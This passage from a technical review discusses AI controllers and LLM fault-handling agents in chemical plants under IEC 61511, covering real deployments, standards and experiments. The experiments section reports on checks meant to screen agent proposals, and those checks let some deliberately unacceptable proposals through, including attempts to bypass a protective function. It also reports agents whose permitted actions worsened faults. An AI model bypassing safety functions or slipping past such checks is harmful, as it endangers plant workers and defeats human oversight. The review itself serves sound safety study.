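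The agencies allow more for other kinds of AI, and describe small predictive models inside modern PLCs that detect anomalies or help to maintain a safe state. But they would limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, CISA recommends requiring a person to intervene at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state.

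Thresholds are more practical than having an operator approve every action. A model that adjusts one setpoint every minute makes 720 changes in a 12-hour shift, and an operator who has to approve them all will soon stop examining them. Approval also adds little if the operator's only information about the plant comes from the model. The guidance therefore recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and even their own senses.

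The agencies also warn that people who rely on AI may overlook safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Such reliance can make the credit for an alarm layer too high even when the model only gives advice. Suppose an operator normally fails to respond to one in ten real high-level alarms. If a model wrongly says that half of the real alarms are false, and the operator believes it every time, the alarm layer's PFD rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a credit of 10 would be more than five times too high.

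The guidance calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching when the model's outputs become unsafe or inaccurate. This is sound, but the fallback, like a hot backup controller, takes over only if something detects the fault. The conventional controller also has to handle the process in whatever state the model leaves it, which may be closer to the limits than the controller's settings allow for. A company should therefore practise the switch under those conditions.

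Another recommendation is to send data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the control network. The US National Security Agency lists this among the key measures in its summary, along with using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). This arrangement suits a model that predicts maintenance needs, but a model that moves valves must also send commands back into the control network, so the arrangement would have to be changed.

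All of the guidance is voluntary. It sets no limit on how much risk reduction a company may claim for an AI component, so companies still need the limit in IEC 61511.

### Harm and unidentified hazards

The limit of ten restricts the credit an analyst may claim for the model, but not the model's actions. A model with no credit can still open the feed valve, and clause 9.3.2 does not make it do so less often. The limit helps only indirectly, by making the company install enough other protection.

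That works only for hazards on the company's list. Clause 8.2.1 requires a description of each identified hazardous event, and every later calculation starts from those descriptions. Suppose an optimiser saves energy by lowering the pressure upstream of a vessel while raising the pressure inside it. Liquid might then flow backwards into a supply tank. The tank has no high-level trip because no operator had ever run the plant that way and the hazard team hadn't thought of it. The analysis would therefore contain no scenario to which the limit could apply, and there would be no SIF to respond.

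A SIF is especially useful against unfamiliar controllers because the company doesn't need to predict every cause of a dangerous condition. The overfill vessel's trip closes the valve on high level whether the cause is a stuck transmitter, a careless operator or a strange output from a model. The company must still have recognised the dangerous condition and installed a sensor to detect it.

Before handing over control, the company should therefore repeat the hazard analysis for everything the model can change. Clause 8.2.3 requires records clear enough to trace how the original team reached its conclusions, so engineers can check them for assumptions that the model might break, such as a maximum feed rate or an operator always opening two valves in the same order. The analysis must also cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance, when the training data may be most limited.

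A team cannot review every combination of deviations for a model with many outputs. If the model controls 20 valves and the team considers each one fully open or fully closed, there are 40 single deviations, which is a manageable number. But there are 760 combinations of two valves, and over a million combinations of all 20. Fixed limits on the outputs make many of these combinations harmless. For the rest, the best protection is equipment that responds to the dangerous condition itself, such as a relief valve with enough capacity for the worst case.

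## AI controllers in plants and in experiments

An AI controller has operated two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. Its outputs have fixed limits, and separate protection is in place in case the controller is wrong. ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, owns the plant, and the automation supplier Yokogawa developed the controller. All the performance figures come from these two companies, which both have an interest in the controller's success.

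### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The valves belong to a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Some of the substances mixed with the butadiene boil at nearly the same temperature, so the liquid level in the column has to stay steady or product quality suffers. The plant also tries to save steam by heating the column with waste heat. Conventional automatic control couldn't balance these two goals when the weather changed, so operators adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article about a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa ran the conference and sponsored the article.

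The companies introduced the controller in stages. Engineers built a simulator of the process and trained a reinforcement-learning model on it. They compared the model's outputs with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and with live data. For six months the model only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system.

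The model controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. In Yokogawa's case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

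Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of tests, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The company reported 40% lower steam use and carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. According to a footnote, this comparison covers only the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant. Sakura said that by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems.

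The column's existing alarms and interlocks remain active, rule-based limits restrict what the model can do, and operators can switch the model off and return to ordinary control. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. In Sakura's words, the model "was never the only safety barrier". Under IEC 61511, the model is part of the BPCS. The companies don't describe it as a protection layer, so a hazard analysis would treat it only as a possible cause of demands on the safety systems.

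The off switch's one weakness is that operators who joined after 2022 may never have run this column the ordinary way, by adjusting two valves every 15 minutes.

### What four years of operation can show

Four years is about 35,000 hours. To support a claim of at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, a company needs about 300,000 failure-free hours, more than eight times as many. If the controller had no dangerous failure in those four years, the record supports this upper limit at 95% confidence:

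3 / 4 years = 0.75 dangerous failures per year

That is more than seven times the 0.1 failures a year that analysts usually assume for an ordinary control loop. The true rate may be far lower, but four years is too short to show it.

The useful record may also be shorter than 35,000 hours. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But its case study describes a new, more stable version that started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and mentions that staff were building another. If each version needs its own evidence, the count restarts with every change. The claim of running "without model-related problems" is also not a count of dangerous failures. Figures for high-level alarms or trips before and after the change would be a better guide, but the companies' accounts don't give any.

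Trouble-free operation also does not test how the model handles rare emergencies. The model has a strong record with changes in the weather because it has handled thousands of them. It may never have operated with a level transmitter stuck at a low reading, and the public record does not show how it would respond. Although Yokkaichi is good evidence that a trained model can do a difficult everyday job for years, it is weak evidence about how often the SIS will have to act when such a model is in control.

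### Other plants, and a shortfall

ENEOS Corporation, from the same group, runs a different AI system at its Kawasaki refinery, developed with the Japanese company Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) reports that it had operated a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, more economically and efficiently than people did. In January 2024 the companies extended it to a unit that distils crude oil, where it tracks 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). A hazard team has far more combinations to consider there than at Yokkaichi, where the AI adjusts two valves.

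Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several AI agents built on Yokogawa's algorithm control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. As at Yokkaichi, training began on a simulator, and the existing interlocks stayed intact. Yokogawa then introduced the agents one part of the unit at a time. The preliminary results in Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* again measure efficiency rather than safety, with savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases.

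Even if all four units had run continuously without a dangerous failure until December 2026, they would have only about 110,000 operating hours in total. An analyst couldn't simply add those hours together, because the models and processes differ.

Some companies have operators review an AI model's recommendations before changing anything in the plant. The German chemical company Evonik does this at two sites, where models recommend operating conditions. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on such a model in late 2024. Evonik's own researchers published the figure in a journal, so outsiders can at least examine the method. The company is also working on sending the models' results to its control systems automatically, which would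 make the models AI controllers.

Owners and suppliers have little reason to publish disappointing results, so the few published ones are valuable. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared a reinforcement-learning controller with ordinary rule-based control, first in a 90-day simulation and then for three days on the real system.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: AI | Real system: rules | Real system: AI |
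|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Security of supply (kelvin, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The AI controller did better on all three measures in simulation but worse on all three in reality, even though the researchers had calibrated the simulator. Three days is too short to settle which controller is better, and results from an energy system may not apply to a chemical reactor. Still, the result is a good argument for the slow introduction at Yokkaichi, where operators could compare six months of recommendations with how the real column behaved.

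### Language-model agents that respond to faults

The controllers described so far run a process from minute to minute. Researchers have also tested large language models on deciding how to keep a plant running after equipment fails, a job that operators do now. Four publications from 2025 and 2026 describe such agents. All involve Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London, and none used a production plant. The models were mostly small, cheap, and much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

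The earliest of these papers, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, July 2025), begins with a planning exercise. The researchers gave each model a random map of operating states and the permitted moves between them, and asked for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. They used 20 maps at each of ten sizes. A checking step rejected invalid routes, and the model could then try up to five more times. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route eventually, in less than five seconds on average. A small open model, Llama 3.2, succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps.

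The second exercise used real hardware, two small heaters with a fan blowing on one of them. GPT-3.5 set the power of both to hold their average temperature steady. Its mean error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a conventional controller. Each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters' temperatures kept changing during that time, so the readings in the model's instructions went out of date and the model needed more attempts.

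The models also made mistakes in physics. In one case a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and in another it ignored heat loss. Before each action, further steps checked that the power was within limits and that the temperature would move towards the setpoint. The rig had no SIS. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that such agents start as advisers, and they name IEC 61511 among the standards a version for real plants would have to meet.

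Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested how AI agents handle faults in two simulated processes that more closely resemble a chemical plant. The first process fills and empties four tanks in sequence, and the agent chooses the next step and which valves and pumps to use. The second is a stirred reactor under conventional control, where the agent may change only the setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow. They tested each AI model ten times on each fault.

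| Process and fault | Successes, GPT-4.1-mini | Successes, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: blocked line | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 78 of 80 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 64. With the tanks, GPT-4o-mini never left out a device it needed, but it switched on extra ones. For example, when the main pump had weakened, it chose the right bypass route but then started the main pump as well. Runs averaged 33 to 52 seconds, depending on the process and the model, which is fast enough for slow processes but not for an overspeeding turbine.

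Before any action took effect, a simulation tested the agent's proposal, and fixed rules compared the result with the plant's interlocks and operating limits. If the agent used up its retries, a conventional fallback took over. Reactor runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures even if the plant stayed safe, so the failure rates are not accident rates.

GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with the tanks, but these can't be compared directly with the 29 tests that support a risk reduction factor of 10. The runs were ten repeats of five faults, and a monitoring program identified the fault for the agent, which is often the hardest part. The simulation could also represent only faults that engineers had modelled in advance.

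### Checking an action before it reaches the plant

In June 2026, the same team (Vyas, Gill and colleagues) set out its design rules in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, which reports no performance figures. They leave low-level control to conventional controllers and keep the interlocks and the SIS above the agent. An external check reviews each of the agent's proposals, and the system records the proposal, the evidence and the verdict. They recommend keeping the model's version fixed and replaying recorded faults after every update. They advise against using a language model where simple rules already cover the faults or where the response must come within milliseconds.

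Once the check accepts a proposal from the language model, the command goes to the plant without a person's approval. The tutorial's statement that the model "never holds execution authority" is true only of the model by itself. For a hazard analysis, the model and its check are therefore one piece of control software and belong to the BPCS.

The largest experiment, from November 2026, tests how much the check contributes. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 SIFs, six of which stop the plant. Each of the 20 scenarios combines up to three faults, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a biased pressure sensor. Without an agent, 18 scenarios end in a plant stop.

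The agent can change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps, and operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. It cannot change a trip limit, bypass a SIF or override a SIF's commands. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five arrangements over 500 runs:

- no check beyond whether the control system can carry out the command
- a second call to the same language model, which acts as a judge
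- a simulation of the next 30 minutes
- fixed rules on evidence, hazards, authority and procedure
- the fixed rules followed by a simulation

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. In the first row, the agent could act again every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted only on new events.

| Model | No check | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
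|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

All the agents prevented some stops. When they acted only on new events, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral reduced stops from 18 to between 5 and 8, a factor of about two to four. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

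The judge was the least convincing check. There were more stops with it in two rows, fewer in one and the same number in the other two. This is unsurprising, because a model that misunderstands a fault may misunderstand it again when it reviews its own proposal. The fixed rules helped the weakest model most, but in a separate test they blocked only 12 of 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals. The blocked proposals included four attempts to bypass a protective function.

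The simulation check started from an exact copy of the simulated plant, which is impossible with a real plant, where the check would rely on sensors. If the overfill vessel's level transmitter stuck at a low reading, the agent and the simulation would both start from a level that was too low, and the check might approve more feed.

### When an agent makes things worse

In one run without a check, a drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. This command was valid and within its permitted range, but it made the controller draw off even more liquid. The low-level trip stopped the plant 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no agent.

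In another run, the hydrogen vent on the reactor had lost capacity. The agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. The plant kept running through the original fault, but these changes upset the column, and the plant later stopped on low level in the drum. Without the agent, it would have stopped on high level elsewhere in the column. An agent can therefore move a demand from one SIF to another, and a hazard analysis that covers only the faulty unit would miss this.

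In follow-up trials, the instructions included more information, describing the drum's level and the control loops. GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still sometimes proposed sending more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was draining.

Shutting down is the right response to some faults. In four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but an agent that keeps trying could use up the time left for an orderly shutdown.

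The SIFs in this experiment had an advantage over real ones because they read the true state of the simulated plant, so sensor faults could not affect them. However, they were not fully separate from the control system, because the pressure controller and the SIS both use the hydrogen vent valve. A restricted valve can therefore raise the pressure and also weaken the response to it. Clause 11.2.10 warns about this combination, although the SIS can also open a separate blowdown valve. The experiment counts plant stops, so it measures how well an agent keeps production going but does not estimate how often the SIS would fail to prevent an accident.

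It also leaves out delay, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent was deciding. GPT-5 nano, acting on new events, took 8 seconds per decision without a check, 28 with the rules and 118 with the simulation. Mistral, running on a local graphics card, took 405 seconds with the simulation. The plant stops about 415 seconds after the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, so on a running plant the Mistral agent would have had about ten seconds left to detect the fault and get the standby pump working.

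## Whether an AI component could earn more than a factor of ten

A company can claim that a trained model that stops the feed pump on high level reduces risk by a factor of at most 10, the same limit that applies to any other ordinary control software. To claim more, the company would have to qualify the model and manage the whole function to IEC 61511, as it would for any SIL 1 function.

A capable model might well pass the tests. If engineers froze it and ran 299 realistic demands without a failure, the result would support a PFD of 0.01, as it would for any device. The rest of the evidence is harder to get, because training data replace the written specification on which the rules rely. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024), in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, agree with Lundteigen that traditional functional safety requirements do not permit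 AI in safety circuits. Their group includes staff of the certification company TÜV Nord, who might have to approve such a circuit.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The most detailed guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that offers information but sets no requirements. The full text is available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into six levels by their effect on a safety function.

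| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the overfill vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to close the shutdown valve |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A model checks the SIS's level transmitter for faults |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | An AI tool writes the program for the high-level trip |
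| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | An AI tool writes a diagnostic display for the SIS |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model controls the level and changes how often the trip must act |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A model estimates the plant's energy bill from exported data |

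Most AI controllers belong at level C, because TR 5469's example for that level is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system.

TR 5469 also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing and analysis of the training data. No known set of methods is sufficient for class III. A simple formula can be class I even if a computer learned its parameters, as long as engineers can analyse and verify them. Deep neural networks are more likely to be class II or III, although the software libraries that run them can be class I.

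Class III technology is acceptable only at level D. Levels A to C also allow learning only during development, so the scheme excludes a liquid-level controller that keeps learning while it runs the vessel. The scheme is stricter than IEC 61511, which accepts any controller in the BPCS if the other layers can handle the demands it causes. But TR 5469 presents its classification only as an example, and a plant owner can ignore it.

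The levels in TR 5469 do not fit well with the factor of ten. Suppose a model that stops the feed pump is credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten. IEC 61511 treats the model as part of the BPCS. TR 5469 defines a safety function more broadly, including other risk reduction measures that keep equipment safe from a specific hazardous event, so the model arguably belongs at level A1. Level C covers AI that provides extra risk reduction, but only if its failure is not critical to the acceptable risk, and here a failed model makes overfills ten times as frequent.

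### Who earns the credit for a limiter

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safer system around a model. A conventional backup can take over when a monitor detects a problem, a supervisor can keep the model's outputs within limits, or several models can vote. Designers can combine these, but TR 5469 says that one is sufficient.

Voting is the least convincing of these on its own. TR 5469 suggests training several models separately so that they are unlikely to fail on the same cases, but separately written programs fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Different training data would help, though a plant may have only one set of operating records. A backup is better, but it depends on the monitor, and TR 5469 warns that models often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

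A limiter is simpler because it doesn't have to detect whether the model is wrong. In the earlier overfill example, the model causes 0.4 demands a year, hardware failures cause 0.1, and the SIF must reduce risk by a factor of 500. Suppose the company now adds a few lines of conventional code that close the feed valve when the level passes 90%, whatever the model commands.

If this limiter runs in the BPCS, it makes the vessel safer but does not relax the requirement on the SIF. The pump-stopping function already has the one credit that clause 9.3.4 allows here. Crediting the limiter instead could make matters worse. If it uses the level loop's transmitter and feed valve, it stops nine in ten of the model's errors but none of the hardware failures:

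0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.14 demands per year left for the SIF

The SIF would then need a factor of 1,400, which is in the SIL 3 range.

Now suppose the limiter has its own transmitter, logic solver and shutoff valve, and the company designs and manages it to IEC 61511 with a PFD of 0.02. The limiter then earns a factor of 50. If it is also independent of the existing SIF, that SIF has to supply a factor of only 500 / 50 = 10, so the company can keep it at SIL 1 instead of upgrading it to SIL 2.

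The limiter earns all of this credit. Its factor of 50 depends on its own transmitter, logic and valve, and is the same whatever sets the feed rate. A better model helps only by causing fewer demands on the limiter. The limiter is in effect another SIF, so a supplier who sells a model and a limiter together cannot describe the model as SIL 1. The limiter loses its credit if the model can change the limiter's settings or supplies its level reading.

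A model that makes the most money near the limit may drive the level up to it every day. The limiter would then be operating in high-demand mode, where its failure rate matters more than its PFD. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.02 corresponds to 0.04 dangerous failures a year, and each would let the level rise past 90% within about a day. With the pump-stopping function and the old SIF still in place, the vessel would overfill 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00004 times a year, which is within the target. This holds only if the limiter fails independently of the other layers.

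The limiter must also restrict the right quantity. A perfectly normal feed rate will overfill the vessel if it continues for long enough. TR 5469 points out that limits on a model's output are usually unsuitable for processes that respond slowly, and refers to mathematical methods for finding the states from which conventional control can still prevent harm. For the vessel, the calculation is short. If the level rises by r per cent a minute and the valve takes τ minutes to close, the limiter must act by the time the level reaches

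100% − r × τ

With a closing time of four minutes, the highest safe limit is 96% for a vessel that fills at 1% a minute and 94% for one that fills at 1.5%. A limiter set at 95% would act in time at the lower rate but too late at the higher one, even if its program works perfectly. Setting the limit very low avoids this, but then the limiter does most of the controlling and the company loses the benefit of the model.

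### Why a learned function is hard to qualify

Engineers cannot easily change a trained model's response to one hazard without affecting its response to others. If they add training examples of foam so that the model stops mistaking it for liquid, the retrained model may handle foam correctly but react more slowly to a real high level. The engineers therefore have to test both responses again.

Protective functions also deal with rare events, which may be missing from the training data, and TR 5469 warns that "what is not in the data cannot be learned". Suppose four different faults can overfill the vessel, and each occurs once in 40 years. The chance that a particular fault appears in ten years of records is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. The chance that all four appear is about one in 400. Engineers can add simulated events, and TR 5469 suggests including severe events in proportion to their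 risk instead of their frequency. However, the model then learns the simulator's behaviour, which may differ from the plant's, and the simulations cover only the emergencies that the simulator's designers thought of.

Drift adds to the PFD much as a hidden fault in a valve does. Suppose changes in the process make the model unreliable on average once in two years, and engineers check for this every three months. Drift alone then contributes an average PFD of about

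0.5 × 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.06

This is more than half of what SIL 1 allows. Monthly checks would reduce it to about 0.02. But repeating the same simulated high level might not reveal the problem, so engineers would have to compare current operating data with the training data.

Retraining corrects drift, but the earlier tests and operating experience are evidence about the old revision. A good simulator could run 299 new tests overnight, which makes frequent retraining more practical, but the company still has to show that the simulator behaves like the plant.

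Engineers can sometimes avoid these problems by keeping the model out of the safety function. They can study what it has learned, write the useful part as an ordinary program, and qualify that program. For example, engineers might learn from a model that a certain difference between inflow and outflow precedes most high levels. They can then program a trip on that difference, which can earn SIL 1 credit like any other conventional function.

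A similar point applies to machine-checked proofs. If engineers can state precisely enough for a proof that the feed valve must close above 90%, they can write a limiter that closes it. A trained model is most useful where nobody can write the rule, such as for recognising a gas leak in camera images. Its credit would then have to come largely from statistical tests. TR 5469 accepts such tests for putting a confidence limit on the error rate, provided the test data resemble the data the model will receive in service.

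### Can a better development process close the gap?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (March 2023, posted to a preprint server in June 2026), Khlaaf argues that following the techniques in IEC 61508 is not enough for machine learning, mainly because a model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A rigorous process can remove bugs from the training software, but the trained model may still open the feed valve at the wrong time.

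Khlaaf still recommends these techniques for the software around the model. Khlaaf also recommends that companies define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. For the vessel, these conditions could be a list of permitted liquids, feed rates and temperatures, and conventional code could shut off the feed if any of them were not met.

The argument is strong against claims to a SIL based on the development process alone. It is weaker against claims that also rest on tests of a frozen model under narrow conditions, because those tests measure what the model has learned. Ordinary software has a milder version of the same problem, since experts also disagree about what good practice proves there.

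Researchers at the University of York have tried to build a fuller argument for reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing method for assuring machine learning. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, planning data and tests, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence for a written safety argument, and if a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. The developers never see the verification team's test plan, so they cannot train the model to pass it.

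The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. The model passed 1,000 trials run by the developers and 500 general trials run by the verification team. It then failed two of its three requirements in 250 trials that started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' trials | General verification | Trials near the obstacle |
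|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones (steps) | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The targeted trials are the most useful part for process plants, because a protective model has to work when the vessel is already close to overflowing, and thousands of hours of ordinary level control would not test that. But with 250 trials, random variation alone could explain a result of 57.6% from a model that truly succeeds 60% of the time. The developers' 60.2% is also too close to the requirement to prove a pass. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the tests compared averages, and an average can meet the requirement even if many missions lasted too long.

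AMLAS-RL gives an assessor a clear record to examine, but following it does not establish a PFD. A collision rate of 7.6% per mission is also far from the performance a SIL 2 function needs.

Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside a SIF only in rare cases. In Lundteigen's part of their presentations, the company would decide what the AI may do, analyse the hazards the AI introduces, and write separate requirements for its task before preparing data or starting training.

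Flehmig's part extends the architecture in TR 5469 to cover years of operation. A monitor checks for unusual inputs and declining performance and reports to a supervisor, who should be a human. A separate component retrains the model offline, and the new version goes into service only after engineers verify it again.

A human supervisor is well suited to deciding whether a model needs retraining, which can take days. If the supervisor must instead notice a wrong output and switch to the backup before the vessel overflows, the safety function depends on an operator's response, and the limit of 10 for alarms applies.

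Klüver and colleagues suggest that AI could reduce dangerous errors by working alongside a conventional channel of a different design. If either channel can close the valve, a faulty model may cause unnecessary shutdowns but cannot stop the conventional channel from closing it. This is probably the safest way to use a model near a SIF, as long as the conventional channel can meet the required SIL alone.

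### A hydrogen forecast outside the safety function

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) puts its models outside the safety function. The framework is designed for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks into a closed space, a set of neural networks estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings. A statistical model then predicts how the gas will spread and how uncertain that prediction is. Operators can use the forecast to act before the concentration reaches the flammable range, which begins at 4% hydrogen in air.

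At that concentration, a separate emergency shutdown system, which runs on a conventional safety logic solver, closes the valves and stops the pumps, whatever the AI predicts. The researchers therefore put the AI at usage level D. They had no data from a ship and tested the AI on published data from leaks in an open-ended channel, where its average error in concentration was almost twice the sensors' precision.

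Level C seems a better fit. The forecast is meant to let operators prevent emergency shutdowns, so it changes the demand rate on the shutdown system. It could also raise that rate if an operator sees a reassuring forecast and decides to wait. The difference matters because level D would allow even class III technology and let the model keep learning in service.

The shared sensors are another weak point. Flehmig and colleagues let the AI and the shutdown system use the same readings. The AI cannot block the shutdown, but a faulty sensor can mislead both. Suppose an analyst credits operators who use the forecast with a factor of 10 and the shutdown system with 100. If a sensor fault defeats both on one leak in 500, the combined PFD is

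0.002 + 0.998 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003

The two layers together then reduce risk by a factor of about 330 instead of 1,000. Separate sensors for the shutdown system would remove most of this problem.

### The rules in late 2026

Requirements for AI in safety functions are being developed in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that builds on TR 5469. AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing it together, according to BSI, the British standards body. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

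The third edition of IEC 61508 would give TS 22440 a formal role. In the draft scope published by BSI, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with TS 22440, but the provision does not extend to class III. Genorma lists this clarification on AI among the main changes to part 1. Part 2 adds requirements on common cause failures. The IEC registered its final text on 29 May 2026 and scheduled voting to close on 13 November.

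These changes could let some AI components earn more than a factor of 10 without altering the limit. Clause 9.3.3 of IEC 61511 already allows a higher credit for a BPCS that meets the standard. If manufacturers can certify class II models under the new IEC 61508, a plant owner will be able to qualify the equipment, although the certificate will cover only the revision the certifier examined.

The limit is in IEC 61511, whose amended 2016 edition remains in force. No change to the limit appears in public accounts of the next edition, such as Marszal's remarks about shutdown switches.

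The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes some safety components. Myklebust and colleagues quote a passage that lists the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The European Parliament gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component.

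The amendments also narrow "safety component" to AI that is likely to harm the health and safety of people or property. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that features which only assist users or optimise performance are no longer automatically high-risk, subject to a condition about the effects of their failure. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission can instead add AI safety requirements under the Machinery Regulation.

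The AI Act and IEC 61511 apply different tests to an optimiser on the overfill vessel. Under IEC 61511, the optimiser is ordinary control software because nobody claims a SIL for it. Under the AI Act, the possibility that its failure could cause a fire may count against the exemption for optimisers, but the Act's high-risk duties would apply only if the product or use also falls within one of its listed categories. Neither classification changes how much credit an analyst may claim in a layer of protection analysis.
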